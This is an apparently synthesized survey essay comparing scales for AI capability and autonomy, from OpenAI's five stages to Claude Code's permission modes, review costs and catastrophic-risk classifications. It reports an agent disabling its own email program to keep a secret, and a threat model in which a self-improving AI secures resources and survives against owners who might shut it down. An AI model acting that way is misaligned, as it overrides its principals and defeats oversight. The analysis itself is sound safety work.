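Chan and colleagues agreed that frequent failures make companies reluctant to give AI products more freedom, but thought this a weak barrier compared with hype and heavy investment. Companies had often deployed systems that then caused harm. They didn't regard greater autonomy as inevitable, and noted that people can campaign to ban some agentic systems while working to make others less harmful.

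### OpenAI's five stages

OpenAI's scale became public through the press. According to PYMNTS, the company showed it to employees on 9 July 2024 and Bloomberg reported it two days later. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) gives the wording of an OpenAI document that Bloomberg reproduced. In paraphrase, the stages are:

1. Chatbots, which can hold a conversation.
2. Reasoners, which solve problems as well as people do.
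3. Agents, which can take actions.
4. Innovators, which can help with inventions.
5. Organizations, which can do all the work of an organisation.

OpenAI's leaders told employees that its systems were at the first stage and close to the second. Goldman (2024) adds in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress* that a reasoner would handle basic problems as well as someone with a doctorate but no tools. Quartz reports that agents could act on a user's behalf for several days.

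The first two stages describe capability, and the third describes autonomy, or at least acting without constant direction. The fourth returns to capability, and the fifth combines the two, because an organisation both solves problems and acts on the solutions. A system can meet a later stage without meeting the earlier ones. A program that proposes new drug molecules helps with invention but may never take an action, and a program that spends days rebooking cancelled flights is an agent but doesn't need doctorate-level problem-solving.

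The stages make more sense as a product plan than as a scientific measure. Each is a kind of system that a company could sell, and OpenAI intended to show the scale to investors. Quartz reports that executives drew up the levels and could change them after feedback from employees, investors and the board. This doesn't prove what OpenAI meant the scale to be. But a scientific measure would need thresholds, and the reported definitions have very few. Axios observed that "human-level problem solving" could be as hard to specify as AGI.

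AGI is not one of the stages, although OpenAI's charter makes it the company's purpose. Goldman suspected that the vagueness was useful. Under OpenAI's structure at the time, its board would decide when the company had reached AGI, and Microsoft's licences would not cover such a system. Goldman was guessing about motives, but publishing a clear threshold would have a real disadvantage for OpenAI.

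Google's levels, by Morris and colleagues, included a separate scale for autonomy, and OpenAI's included systems that act for several days on someone's behalf, which requires considerable autonomy. Yet Axios also claimed that neither company's levels mentioned the possibility of autonomous AI.

The third stage matters most to the question of drift from tools to agents, because it shows that OpenAI, a leading developer, was already planning in mid-2024 to move from systems that answer questions to systems that act. OpenAI may have been anticipating customer demand, but it made the plan before most customers could have asked for such systems.

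### Which tasks, which people

A percentile means little without agreement on which tasks are tested and which people take the test. Morris and colleagues left both questions partly open. They proposed no benchmark and did not specify what share of tasks a system must pass to count as general at a given level, saying only that it would probably be very high but less than 100 per cent.

The missing number, the share of tasks a system must pass, can change a rating a lot. Suppose a benchmark has ten tasks, and a system is at the 95th percentile on eight of them and the 30th on the other two. If the required share is 80 per cent, the system is an Expert AGI. If it is 90 per cent, the same system falls two levels to Emerging. Splitting each of the eight strong tasks into three would then make it an Expert AGI again, because it would pass 24 of 26 tasks, or about 92 per cent.

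A system's rating also depends on the comparison group. A translation program might do better than 60 per cent of bilingual adults but only 20 per cent of professional translators. It would rate as Competent against the first group and Emerging against the second, although both groups consist of skilled adults.

The table also has only two columns for generality, one for narrow systems and one for general ones, so a model that handles most office work but can't learn a new skill fits neither well. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel later divided generality into several levels, but people can still mean different things by the word. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) lists eight meanings in machine learning, including the variety of tasks a system can do, the variety of data it can handle, and whether it can handle tasks that weren't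 in its training.

### Ladders as targets

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues mainly object to using AGI as a goal at all. They argue that researchers already chase top scores on popular benchmarks because high scores bring money and reputation, even when the scores are poor indicators of performance in real use. A numbered ladder could add to this pressure by giving a company at level 2 a reason to aim for announcing level 3. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues would prefer that researchers pursue many specific goals and give reasons for each.

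The 2023 paper "Levels of AGI", by Morris and colleagues, has been credited with openly examining disagreements about AGI. It also recommends low levels of autonomy for some purposes, so a higher level on its autonomy scale is a poor goal in itself. But its talk of "unlocking" levels undermines this advice by making them sound like rewards.

The danger is greater when a single scale combines capability with autonomy. *How Far Are We From AGI* (2024) adopts Morris and colleagues' six principles for defining AGI but has three levels. A system reaches the top level only if it can improve itself toward a vague goal without any human intervention. A system whose developer kept people involved could never reach that level, however capable it became. Anyone who used the scale to measure progress would therefore have to count human oversight as a shortcoming.

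### The cognitive framework of 2026

Google DeepMind returned to the measurement problem in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, March 2026), whose authors include Morris and two others from the 2023 team. The paper replaces the undefined set of tasks with ten mental faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

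To test a system, researchers first give it a range of tasks for each faculty. The questions must be ones it can't have seen in training, and an independent party checks the results. The researchers then give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. Finally, they calculate the percentage of the sample that the system outperforms on each faculty.

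The result is a profile of ten scores. A system below the median on any faculty would probably struggle with some real-world tasks. A system above the median on all ten matches at least half the people in the sample on each faculty, and one at the 99th percentile on all ten matches almost anyone in the sample.

*A Definition of AGI* (2025) also tests ten components of cognition, but gives each a weight of 10 per cent and adds them into a single score. A system with perfect scores on nine components and zero on the tenth would score 90 per cent overall, while Burnell and colleagues' profile would show the gap.

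Their sample changes what a percentile means, so percentiles from the two frameworks are not interchangeable. Suppose 5 per cent of the adults in the sample can program. A system that writes worse code than all of them, but better code than everyone else, outperforms 95 per cent of the sample on that task. The 2023 rules compare it only with people who can program, so under those rules it would rate no higher than Emerging.

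Burnell and colleagues specify which faculties the tests must cover, but many of the tests don't exist yet, with large gaps in metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. They also leave open how to combine several tasks into one score for a faculty. Tools make scores harder to interpret, because if a system can search the internet during a history test, its score reflects its ability to search and is a poor measure of its memory. Burnell and colleagues would still test the whole system, including any built-in tools, because that is what people will use, and they would give the human sample the same tools.

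The main text has no equivalent of the 2023 autonomy scale. It covers planning and computer control, which an agent needs, but not whether anyone allows the system to use these abilities. Burnell and colleagues leave a system's tendencies, such as its willingness to take risks, to other research, and say that developers must test each real deployment separately. Metacognition is the faculty most closely related to autonomy, because Morris and colleagues thought that the higher levels of autonomy might work well only if a system could judge when to ask a person for help. It is also one of the faculties that still lack good tests.

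If a developer removed the approval step from an assistant that asks before every purchase, so that it bought without asking, none of the ten scores in its profile would change.

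## Separating an agent's autonomy from its capability (2025–2026)

Removing an assistant's approval step changes the role of its user. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) rank agents by that role. They define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement. They argue that developers can deliberately choose an agent's level of autonomy without changing its model, tools or surroundings.

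Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, which may be another AI system. For example, a chatbot that passes a medical question to a specialist agent is that agent's user. They also separate autonomy from agency. In their examples, agency depends mainly on the agent's tools, which makes it close to efficacy. An agent that can only call a calculator, but runs unsupervised in the background all day, has little agency and a lot of autonomy. An agent with many tools that keeps asking for feedback has more agency but less autonomy.

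### One request at five levels

| Level | The user's role | Who plans the work | How the user can intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user | Does the work and calls on the agent for help |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both | Edits the plan and the results, or takes over any task |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent, with the user's advice | Pauses the agent and asks for changes, but may be unable to take over |
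| 4 | Approver | The agent | Approves or rejects certain actions and supplies passwords |
| 5 | Observer | The agent | Reads the logs or switches the agent off |

In the running example, a user wants to understand how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022. The agent's model can operate a computer through its screen, and its tools let it browse the web, run code and write documents. The task, model and tools stay the same at every level.

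When the user is the operator, the agent mostly waits for the user to act. It suggests queries when the user opens a search engine, summarises a report when the user presses a button, and completes lines of code once the user starts to analyse a dataset. The agent might be able to plan the whole project, but the user does the planning.

A user acting as a collaborator edits the agent's draft plan, perhaps assigning the agent the reports to read and keeping the hypotheses and data analysis for themselves. The two then work in parallel on a shared document. When the agent can't get past a paywall, it tells the user, who decides to skip the article. If the agent starts inventing references, the user can take over.

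A user in the consultant role can comment on the agent's work but can't edit it directly. For example, if the user says they want to see the research questions before any data analysis, the agent rewrites its plan. As it works, it asks the user which parts of the literature to explore further and checks its references with them.

An approver lists beforehand which actions need approval, such as logging in to a website. The agent shows its plan but doesn't invite comments. It chooses the datasets itself and stops only to ask for a password or access key, or to confirm that the report should be a casual document with bullet points. At the consultant level, it might have asked the user how the report should look.

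A user acting as an observer receives a finished report with code and charts. The agent works around every obstacle on its own, and the user can stop it but not redirect it.

The names are easy to confuse with those of Morris and colleagues, who used "consultant" and "collaborator" for the AI's role rather than the user's. On their scale, a collaborator has more autonomy than a consultant, but here an agent has more autonomy when its user is a consultant than when its user is a collaborator. An agent at the approver level is at level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's list for actions that need approval and at level 7 or above for all others.

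Feng and colleagues don't regard higher levels of autonomy as better. They recommend the operator level for high-stakes expert work and for people who are learning a skill, and the approver level for tasks with many minor decisions. They think the risks of the observer level may outweigh its benefits in most cases. Their exceptions are closed environments such as simulations, and tasks so complex that human involvement makes the result worse.

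### The least help an agent needs

Most tests of agents record only whether the agent completes a task alone. Feng and colleagues point out that such a test can exaggerate the difference between two agents. One agent might earn money by itself, while another fails the test because it needs a single approval. If any user would give that approval, the two agents pose similar risks.

They therefore propose an assisted evaluation, which finds the least human involvement at which an agent reaches a chosen success rate, *T*:

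1. The agent attempts the tasks with no help. If its success rate is at least *T*, it is at the observer level.
2. If it falls short, it tries again with a standby user who only approves or rejects. If it still falls short, the user also gives advice, and becomes more involved in each further round until the agent reaches *T*.
3. The testers read the record of what the user did in the successful round and assign the level that matches.

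The standby user may be a person or another AI system. Testers need five rounds to work down to the operator level, so they can save money by starting at the level they expect and moving up or down.

Suppose an agent completes 40 per cent of its tasks alone, 60 per cent with approvals and 85 per cent with advice. It is at the consultant level if *T* is 80 per cent but at the approver level if *T* is 50 per cent, so a published level means little without the value of *T*.

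The test also doesn't quite measure what the definition describes. If the developer replaced the model with a better one that completed 80 per cent of the tasks alone, the agent would move from the consultant to the observer level without any change in its permissions. An agent whose developer makes it wait for approval would fail the first round, however capable it is, because nobody answers. The test therefore gives the same result for an agent that can't do the work alone and one that isn't allowed to. Testers could distinguish them by repeating the first round with the approval step switched off.

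### Four scores for each system

Feng and colleagues hold the model and tools fixed to isolate autonomy. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel instead score a system from 0 to 5 on each of four dimensions, and the scores together form its agentic profile.

The autonomy scores follow the levels of driving automation. At 1, a system does a single task by itself. At 2, it does several, but a person must be ready to take control at any time. At 3, it does most tasks independently and needs human input for critical decisions. At 4, it can do everything in certain circumstances, and at 5 it needs no oversight.

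The efficacy score combines a system's potential impact on its environment with the type of environment. A simulated environment has fixed boundaries, and people can often reset it. In a mediated environment, the system affects the outside world only through people. In a physical environment, the system acts on objects directly.

| Impact | Simulated | Mediated | Physical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
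| Minor | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Intermediate | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Comprehensive | 3 | 4 | 5 |

Below the top row, each step down or to the right adds one point. A robot with a minor impact on a real room scores 3, the same as an adviser whose users make substantial and lasting changes on its recommendation. This assumes that a step down is worth the same as a step to the right, which nobody has measured. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe the scores as initial guidance and suggest that the weights may need adjusting, or that speed, scale and reversibility should count too. They also mention empowerment as a possible measure for the rows. It runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much a system's actions can influence what it later perceives.

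A system scores 1 for goal complexity if it has a single goal that it can pursue directly, and 2 if the goal takes a more complex sequence of actions. At 3, it breaks a goal into subgoals, and at 4, it has to balance and order many subgoals. At 5, it can set its own goals and interpret vague ones. Generality is 1 for a system that handles one task, 2 for a family of related tasks, 3 for several different domains, 4 for most human cognitive work, and 5 for all of it.

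Kasirzadeh and Gabriel illustrated the method in 2025 with four well-known systems, and the language models among them are now several generations old.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

AlphaGo chooses its moves without supervision, but people start and end its games and deal with technical problems. It affects only a simulated board and has a single goal. ChatGPT-3.5 writes its own answers but needs a person to prompt it and check the results, and it influences the world only through its readers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from the AI company Anthropic, could also control a browser, call other programs and carry out long sequences of actions. Waymo's car drives on real roads,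 balancing safety, speed and comfort, and may request human assistance in unusual situations. It scores low on generality because it only drives.

As with Parasuraman and colleagues' four functions, the profiles can rank only some pairs of systems. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools matches or exceeds AlphaGo and ChatGPT-3.5 on every dimension, but it is lower than Waymo's car on autonomy and efficacy and higher on generality.

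A system's profile can change when a developer adds tools or memory, or when a company releases the same system to hundreds of millions of people. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also expect better reasoning to increase autonomy, because a system can then overcome more obstacles without guidance. Under Feng and colleagues' definition, better reasoning would not change a system's autonomy unless the user's role also changed.

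### One level for ability, another for permission

In July 2026, Zheng, Dong and colleagues at the oil company ExxonMobil proposed rating an agent's ability and permission separately in *Separating Capability from Permission*. They start from how companies treat employees, who may be fully able to do a job and still need approval for it. They credit Feng and colleagues with describing the user's role clearly, but object that the five levels come with no method for assessing what an agent can do or what could go wrong at a given level of autonomy.

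Their two scales run in parallel:

| Level | Capability (C) | Allowed autonomy (A) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Returns a result when someone calls it, like a pattern-recognition model | Does one limited task when a person calls it |
| 2 | Reasons well enough to help people decide | Gives advice, while people carry out every action |
| 3 | Plans, uses tools and completes tasks that people define | Acts under supervision, with approval, reversible actions or other safeguards |
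| 4 | Works out and completes an open-ended job from a goal | Pursues a goal within fixed limits, with nobody approving individual steps |
| 5 | Runs a whole operation, monitoring and adapting as it goes | Acts within policies the organisation has set, without routine human intervention |

Reviewers assess capability first, and that sets the highest level of autonomy they may allow, so a C3 system can be given at most A3 and a C4 system at most A4. They then consider how much harm the system could do, whether people could reverse its actions and who would be accountable. If the risk is too high, they choose a lower level. If the risk is too high even at A1, the developers have to redesign the system.

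ExxonMobil has used the framework for two systems. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. Its component agents are only at C3, but together they find a gap, diagnose the cause and start a repair, which makes the whole system C4. Zheng and colleagues allow it only A3, because an unsupervised repair could corrupt other data. The other helps engineers review about 20,000 field reports a year. It is rated C3 but only A2, so it gives advice and people do the rest. Data repairs are reversible and staff can check them against reliable records, but a wrong choice of equipment is hard to undo once it is down a well, and interpreting the reports often takes engineering experience that no database contains.

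The two cases show that a company can give systems less autonomy than they could handle, but they don't establish whether this prevents accidents. That would require a comparison with similar systems at other levels of autonomy.

### Classifying a coding agent

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reads and edits files, runs commands and uses the network. According to Anthropic's *permission modes*, users can switch between several modes during a session without changing the model. The ratings below apply the published definitions to four of these modes, and some of the ratings are debatable.

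| Mode | What happens | Feng and colleagues | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, autonomy only | Zheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | The agent asks before most edits, commands and network access | 2 | 2 | C4, A3 |
| Plan | The agent proposes changes and normally can't edit until the user approves | 2 | 2 | C4, A2 |
| Auto | A second model reviews actions instead of the user | 4 | 3 or 4 | C4, A3 or A4 |
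| Bypass | The agent acts with almost no prompts or checks | 4 or 5 | 4 or 5 | C4, A4 |

The capability rating is the easiest to assign, because Zheng and colleagues give advanced coding agents as their example of C4. Plan mode fits the collaborator level closely, since the user can open the proposed plan in a text editor and change it. Manual mode is harder to place, because the agent does much of the planning, more than an operator's assistant would, but must ask before most actions. Bypass mode has no exact place on Feng and colleagues' scale. The agent needs almost no involvement from the user, as at level 5, but the user can still change its mode during a session, and at level 5 the only control is an off-switch.

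The schemes differ most in how they classify auto mode. In this mode, a second model, called a classifier, blocks actions that look destructive or go beyond the request. If it blocks three in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user for approval. The user is now an approver, and rarely needs to act, so autonomy has risen from level 2 to level 4 on Feng and colleagues' scale. The classifier doesn't count as a user because it didn't make the request.

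Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, however, say that the external control that limits a system's autonomy may come from another AI system. Replacing an agent's human reviewer with an automated one may then barely increase its autonomy. Zheng and colleagues allow unapproved actions at A3 if there are safeguards against harm. Auto mode could stay at A3 if the classifier is such a safeguard, but it belongs at A4 if what matters is that nobody supervises the steps. A company that had approved the agent for A3 would have to decide which level applies before letting its staff use auto mode.

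Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's autonomy scores are also ambiguous because they describe what a system "can" do independently. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a 3 because it was able to carry out long sequences of actions without direct supervision, but they didn't say what its users had allowed. Rated the same way, Claude Code would get at least a 3 in every mode, and switching from manual to auto would not change its score.

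Their efficacy score is also hard to apply to Claude Code. It can delete files or change a live website with nobody in between, so its environment isn't mediated, but it doesn't handle physical objects either. Its impact is intermediate, so it scores 3 if software counts as mediated and 4 if it counts as physical. Its scores for goal complexity (4) and generality (3) are more straightforward.

Efficacy can still distinguish settings that look alike on a scale of user involvement. In a fifth mode, "don't ask", Claude Code refuses any action that would otherwise need an answer from the user, instead of asking, unless someone has approved the action in advance. Neither this mode nor bypass mode involves the user much. But an agent in "don't ask" mode may be able to do little more than read files and run a few listed commands, while one in bypass mode can do almost anything the computer permits.

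*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 deployed agents, including Claude Code. To qualify, an agent needed an autonomy score of at least 3 on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, which Staufer and colleagues treated as equivalent to the collaborator level. They know these scales well, but the equivalence is surprising because a score of 3 describes a system that works mostly alone and needs a person only for critical decisions. That seems closer to the approver level, two levels higher, where the agent does nearly all the work rather than sharing it.

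### Whether capability sets a ceiling

If the same coding agent can run in five modes, its capability alone doesn't determine its autonomy. Developers may still be unable to choose any level, however. Zheng and colleagues treat capability as an upper limit on autonomy, and the effort that human review requires may in effect set a minimum.

Taken literally, the ceiling on autonomy is too low for some simple machines. A thermostat is at C1 at most, so it should have no more than A1, where a system acts only when a person calls it, yet people can safely leave it to run by itself. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that a less capable system may have more freedom if its scope is narrow enough, but they don't include this exception in their table. A thermostat can have full control of the heating but couldn't manage a household budget, because capability limits the range of tasks for which autonomy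 is useful.

Developers can also give an agent more permission than it can handle. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave several agents separate virtual machines, email accounts, unrestricted ability to run commands and, in some cases, administrator rights. The agents could also rewrite their own instructions. They had features that let them resume work at intervals, but they rarely used these to pursue a goal and kept asking for detailed instructions even when told to act alone. Faults in the scheduling software may explain part of this, but Shapira and colleagues saw no change after fixing them.

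The agents did not always ask when they should have. One disabled its own email program to try to keep a secret, without properly checking that the secret was gone. Shapira and colleagues put their agents at level 2 on Mirsky's scale, where a system handles well-defined parts of a job by itself. At level 3, it must also decide when to hand control back. Mirsky's example is a surgical robot that stitches a wound alone but calls a surgeon if there is unexpected bleeding. Changing their permissions would not have raised these agents to level 3, because they could not reliably recognise when a task was beyond them.

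The same is true of the middle levels of Feng and colleagues' scale. A programmer can easily make an agent that asks before every action or one that never asks. But an agent whose user acts as a consultant or an approver has to judge when advice would help and which actions are consequential, and Feng and colleagues list both as unsolved problems. A developer whose model lacks that judgement may have to choose between constant interruptions and hardly any oversight.

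Anthropic seems to link permission to capability in practice. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, auto mode worked with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 at launch. Newer models support it too, but older ones such as Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 do not. An agent can also safely have more freedom if the classifier reviewing it catches more of its mistakes.

### What review costs, and what it catches

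A developer can always lower an agent's autonomy by adding approval steps, but these may not produce much oversight. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 per cent of permission prompts during manual review, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. Most prompts probably concerned harmless commands, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users weren't reading the prompts.

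Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and, at some point, asked each one to approve a clearly dangerous command. Only 143, or 13.6 per cent, refused. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic published these results to justify removing the prompts by default, and the testers might have been more careful with their own projects. Even so, the decline during a session suggests that additional prompts can make each one less effective.

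Suppose a task involves 40 prompts that each take 10 seconds to read, and a developer's time costs $1 a minute. Reviewing the task then costs about $6.67. If one task in 100 includes a dangerous command and the reviewer catches every one, reviewing is worthwhile once the average damage exceeds $667. If the reviewer catches only 13.6 per cent, the damage has to exceed about $4,900. For many everyday coding tasks, manual mode would cost more than it saves.

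People may oversee an agent better by reviewing fewer, larger decisions. Users rejected 39 per cent of the whole plans Claude Code presented, compared with 3 per cent of individual prompts. A rejected plan isn't necessarily dangerous, as the user may have wanted something else, but the higher rate suggests that people read plans. An agent that asks once about its plan may therefore be under closer human direction than one that asks 40 times about its commands, although counting approvals would suggest the opposite.

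People can also misunderstand the role a designer has given them. Lassiter and Bent cite a 2026 study by Shome and colleagues in which some users misjudged when they had to take over from an agent. Users also often don't choose their role. *From Tool to Agent* (2026) observes that a worker who uses an AI system may not have chosen its level of autonomy, and may not benefit from that autonomy or be responsible for the results. With Claude Code, Anthropic sets the default, a company's administrators can turn auto mode off, and the developer using it chooses among the remaining modes.

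*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) accepts that autonomy is a separate design dimension, but notes that the literature has no systematic account of how to adjust it. A developer also has to find a level of autonomy at which the agent is worth using.

Suppose an agent saves $5 of work per coding task, and its mistakes cost an average of $8 per task if nobody reviews its work. Without review, each task loses $3. With a perfect reviewer who costs $6.67 per task, each task loses $1.67. If a better model then reduces the average cost of unreviewed mistakes to $2, the agent gains $3 per task without review and still loses $1.67 with it. The developer can choose either setting, but the improvement in capability has made only the more autonomous one profitable.

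The result reverses when mistakes are expensive. If an agent saves an engineer $50 of work on choosing equipment for an oil well, and its unreviewed mistakes cost an average of $500 per task, it loses $450 per task without review and gains about $43 with a perfect reviewer. It would have to become more than ten times as reliable to be worth using without review. Even then, using it with review would remain more profitable until its unreviewed mistakes cost less than $6.67 per task.

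## Whether a higher level means a higher risk (2018–2026)

Nobody has past cases from which to estimate the worst harms AI might cause, so writers have tried to judge them from the kind of system involved. *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* (Turchin and Denkenberger, 2018) covers only catastrophes that would kill everyone or end civilisation. It leaves out lesser harms such as unemployment and accidents with self-driving cars.

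Their main scale is the AI's power, which they expect to grow over time. It has three levels:

- **Narrow AI** can't improve itself. It includes programs that play games or drive cars, and robots with some command of language.
- **Young AI** is slightly more capable than people and has begun to improve itself, but its owners or rival systems could still stop it.
- **Mature AI** has taken control of the world.

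At each level, they also asked whose actions would cause the catastrophe. The cause could be human error, terrorism, company owners who accept a small chance of disaster for profit, an arms race in which each side behaves rationally, or the AI's own faults or goals. One column of their table covers tools and oracles, which might contribute to a catastrophe without acting themselves.

### Catastrophes from narrow AI

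Turchin and Denkenberger argue that narrow AI could cause a catastrophe if it is superhuman in a single dangerous field. A computer virus might imitate its victims' emails well enough to get them to install it, then spread to aircraft, factories and household robots. Terrorists might use narrow AI to design pathogens. A nuclear control system might choose a disastrous plan, or a government might use mass surveillance to establish a global dictatorship. In a slower scenario, entertainment and drugs developed with AI might be so addictive that people withdraw from normal life and have fewer children.

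Turchin and Denkenberger left the relative probabilities of these scenarios to later work. They thought a virus that affected only one kind of target would not cause extinction. Extinction would take many viruses at once, or one designed for maximum damage that could reach almost every computer. If such viruses appeared gradually, antivirus companies might be able to prepare.

If any of these scenarios is realistic, extreme harm does not require a general or highly autonomous system. The virus's power would come from the number of machines it could reach, and software that designs pathogens would only have to display a result.

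Turchin and Denkenberger also retell a Stanislaw Lem story about an oracle whose advice looks harmless. It recommends a certain toothpaste and, separately, a treatment for baldness. Each activates a gene, and the two genes are dangerous only in combination. People had asked the oracle how to stop population growth, and it searched for the best solution without any wish to harm anyone.

Turchin and Denkenberger estimate that risk will peak after an AI first begins to improve itself and before any AI or group of AIs gains global power, rather than rise steadily with power. During that period, an AI would be under time pressure because its owners might switch it off or rivals might overtake it. An AI with good aims might then behave much like one with bad aims, since both would first need to secure resources and survive. Turchin and Denkenberger expect the danger to diminish later because they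 think an AI that already runs the world is unlikely to break down.

A lower risk at the last level doesn't make it safe to aim for that level, because getting there means passing through the earlier ones. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 2 per cent while AI is narrow, 20 per cent while it is young and 5 per cent once it is mature. A world that stops at narrow AI faces a 2 per cent risk, while one that continues to mature AI faces 1 − (0.98 × 0.80 × 0.95), or about 26 per cent. But stopping may also be risky. Turchin and Denkenberger worry that people might be unable to control dangerous biotechnology without superintelligent AI. If stopping added a 30 per cent chance of an engineered pandemic that mature AI would have prevented, it would be more dangerous than continuing.

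### The case against full autonomy

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues at Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, rank systems by autonomy in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025). A system's level depends on how much the AI model determines what the program does. They argue that the more control people give up to an agent, the more risks arise.

| Level | What the model determines | What people still determine |
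|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about the program's course; the program just displays its output | The whole course of the program |
| Router | Which of the available paths the program takes | How each path works |
| Tool call | Which tool to use, and with what inputs | What the tools do |
| Multi-step agent | Which steps to take, when and how, and whether to continue | Which functions exist |
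| Fully autonomous agent | The code itself, which it writes and runs | Nothing, once it is running |

Mitchell and colleagues examined how increasing autonomy affects fourteen values, such as safety, privacy and efficiency. They concluded that risk rises for nine of them. For the other five, including efficiency and equity, more autonomy can bring both benefits and risks.

Much of their argument concerns steps that nobody checks. A reader may notice a chatbot's wrong answer before acting on it, but an agent may use the same mistake to choose a tool and then base further steps on the result. Actions that each look safe can also do harm together. An agent that operates a computer as a person would can delete files or spend money from a stored card without setting off an alarm, and an attacker who hijacks it may gain the same access.

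Mitchell and colleagues objected most strongly to the last level, at which an agent writes and runs its own code, because developers no longer control that code. At the lower levels, developers decide what the program can run, so they can, for example, block it from communicating with outsiders. An agent at the last level might create a security breach that its developers had not foreseen. Mitchell and colleagues found "no clear benefit" to full autonomy and recommended semi-autonomous systems that people can still control.

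They reached these conclusions by collecting statements about agents from research, industry surveys, case studies and news reports, and reasoning about each value. They did not compare accident rates at different levels. Some of their reasoning also does not fully support the conclusion. For example, they mark the risks of human-like behaviour as rising with autonomy, but explain only that systems at every level pose these risks.

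The table also classifies some supervised agents as fully autonomous. The last row requires only that a system create and execute new code, which a coding agent does even if it waits for its user's approval before running a script. Elsewhere, Mitchell and colleagues define full autonomy more narrowly, as the ability to write and run code "beyond predefined constraints". Under that definition, the approval step could keep the agent out of the last level.

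The main historical example is a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading toward North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared warning systems and found the error. This is a good reason to require a human decision before a launch. But the computers had only displayed a warning, so a system with very little autonomy helped create the danger.

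Mitchell and colleagues discuss several arguments for full autonomy, including that it might help researchers understand human intelligence and that general AI might solve problems such as hunger. They reply that developers could build general AI without giving it full autonomy. The objection that human control does not always reduce risk is harder to answer. Feng and colleagues point out that users can introduce errors when the information is too complex for them.

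Suppose an agent makes a mistake in 2 per cent of tasks. A reviewer catches half of these mistakes but also spoils one in every 200 tasks that the agent got right. Review then lowers the share of tasks that go wrong to about 1.5 per cent. If a better agent makes mistakes in only 0.5 per cent of tasks, the same reviewer raises the share to about 0.75 per cent. The reviewer does more harm than good when the agent's error rate is below about 1 per cent.

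This calculation treats all errors as equally serious. If one of the agent's rare mistakes could start a war, a reviewer who catches half of them may be worth keeping, even if that reviewer also spoils many harmless tasks. The reply is therefore most convincing where mistakes are frequent enough to measure and none is disastrous.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel agree that full autonomy is not a desirable goal, but they allow an exception for a system that is reliably aligned, has very limited capabilities and has no effect outside a contained environment. A Go program playing on a simulated board might qualify.

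Mitchell and colleagues' argument is stronger for changes to one system than for comparisons between systems. If the model, tools and environment stay the same, removing a competent overseer usually makes serious harm more likely. But an unattended spam filter is much less dangerous than a missile battery whose officer approves every launch, even though the filter is more autonomous.

### Six pairs of systems

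Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's agentic profiles give each system four scores, one of them for autonomy, but these don't automatically produce a single ranking. Under a cautious rule, one profile is higher than another only if at least one of its scores is higher and none is lower. This rule ranks only three of the six possible pairs among AlphaGo, ChatGPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools and Waymo's car.

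| Pair | Higher profile | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo and Claude | Claude | Equal on autonomy, higher on the rest |
| AlphaGo and Waymo | Waymo | Higher on all four |
| ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude | Claude | Equal on generality, higher on the rest |
| AlphaGo and ChatGPT-3.5 | Neither | AlphaGo leads on autonomy, ChatGPT-3.5 on the rest |
| ChatGPT-3.5 and Waymo | Neither | ChatGPT-3.5 leads on generality, Waymo on the rest |
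| Claude and Waymo | Neither | Claude leads on generality, Waymo on autonomy and efficacy |

To rank all four systems, someone has to decide how much of one dimension makes up for a lack of another. The simplest way is to multiply each score by a weight and add the results. If *a*, *e*, *c* and *g* are the weights for autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality, Claude's total minus Waymo's is

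(3*a* + 3*e* + 4*c* + 3*g*) − (4*a* + 4*e* + 4*c* + 2*g*) = *g* − *a* − *e*.

Claude therefore ranks above Waymo only if generality has more weight than autonomy and efficacy combined. If every weight is 1, Waymo leads 14 to 13. If generality has a weight of 3 and the others stay at 1, Claude leads 19 to 18. A road safety regulator might prefer the first set of weights, and someone worried about misuse in many fields might prefer the second. No set of positive weights could put AlphaGo above Claude, because AlphaGo doesn't score higher than Claude on any property.

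The labels also affect the result, because the scores are ordinal. Relabelling generality levels 1, 2 and 3 as 1, 2 and 5 keeps their order but puts Claude ahead of Waymo by 15 to 14, even with equal weights. The cautious rule avoids this problem because it never adds the scores.

Adding scores can also give absurd results. A system that can only observe its environment scores 0 for efficacy. If it scored 5 on each of the other three dimensions, its total would be 15, higher than the total for Waymo's car, even though it couldn't directly change anything.

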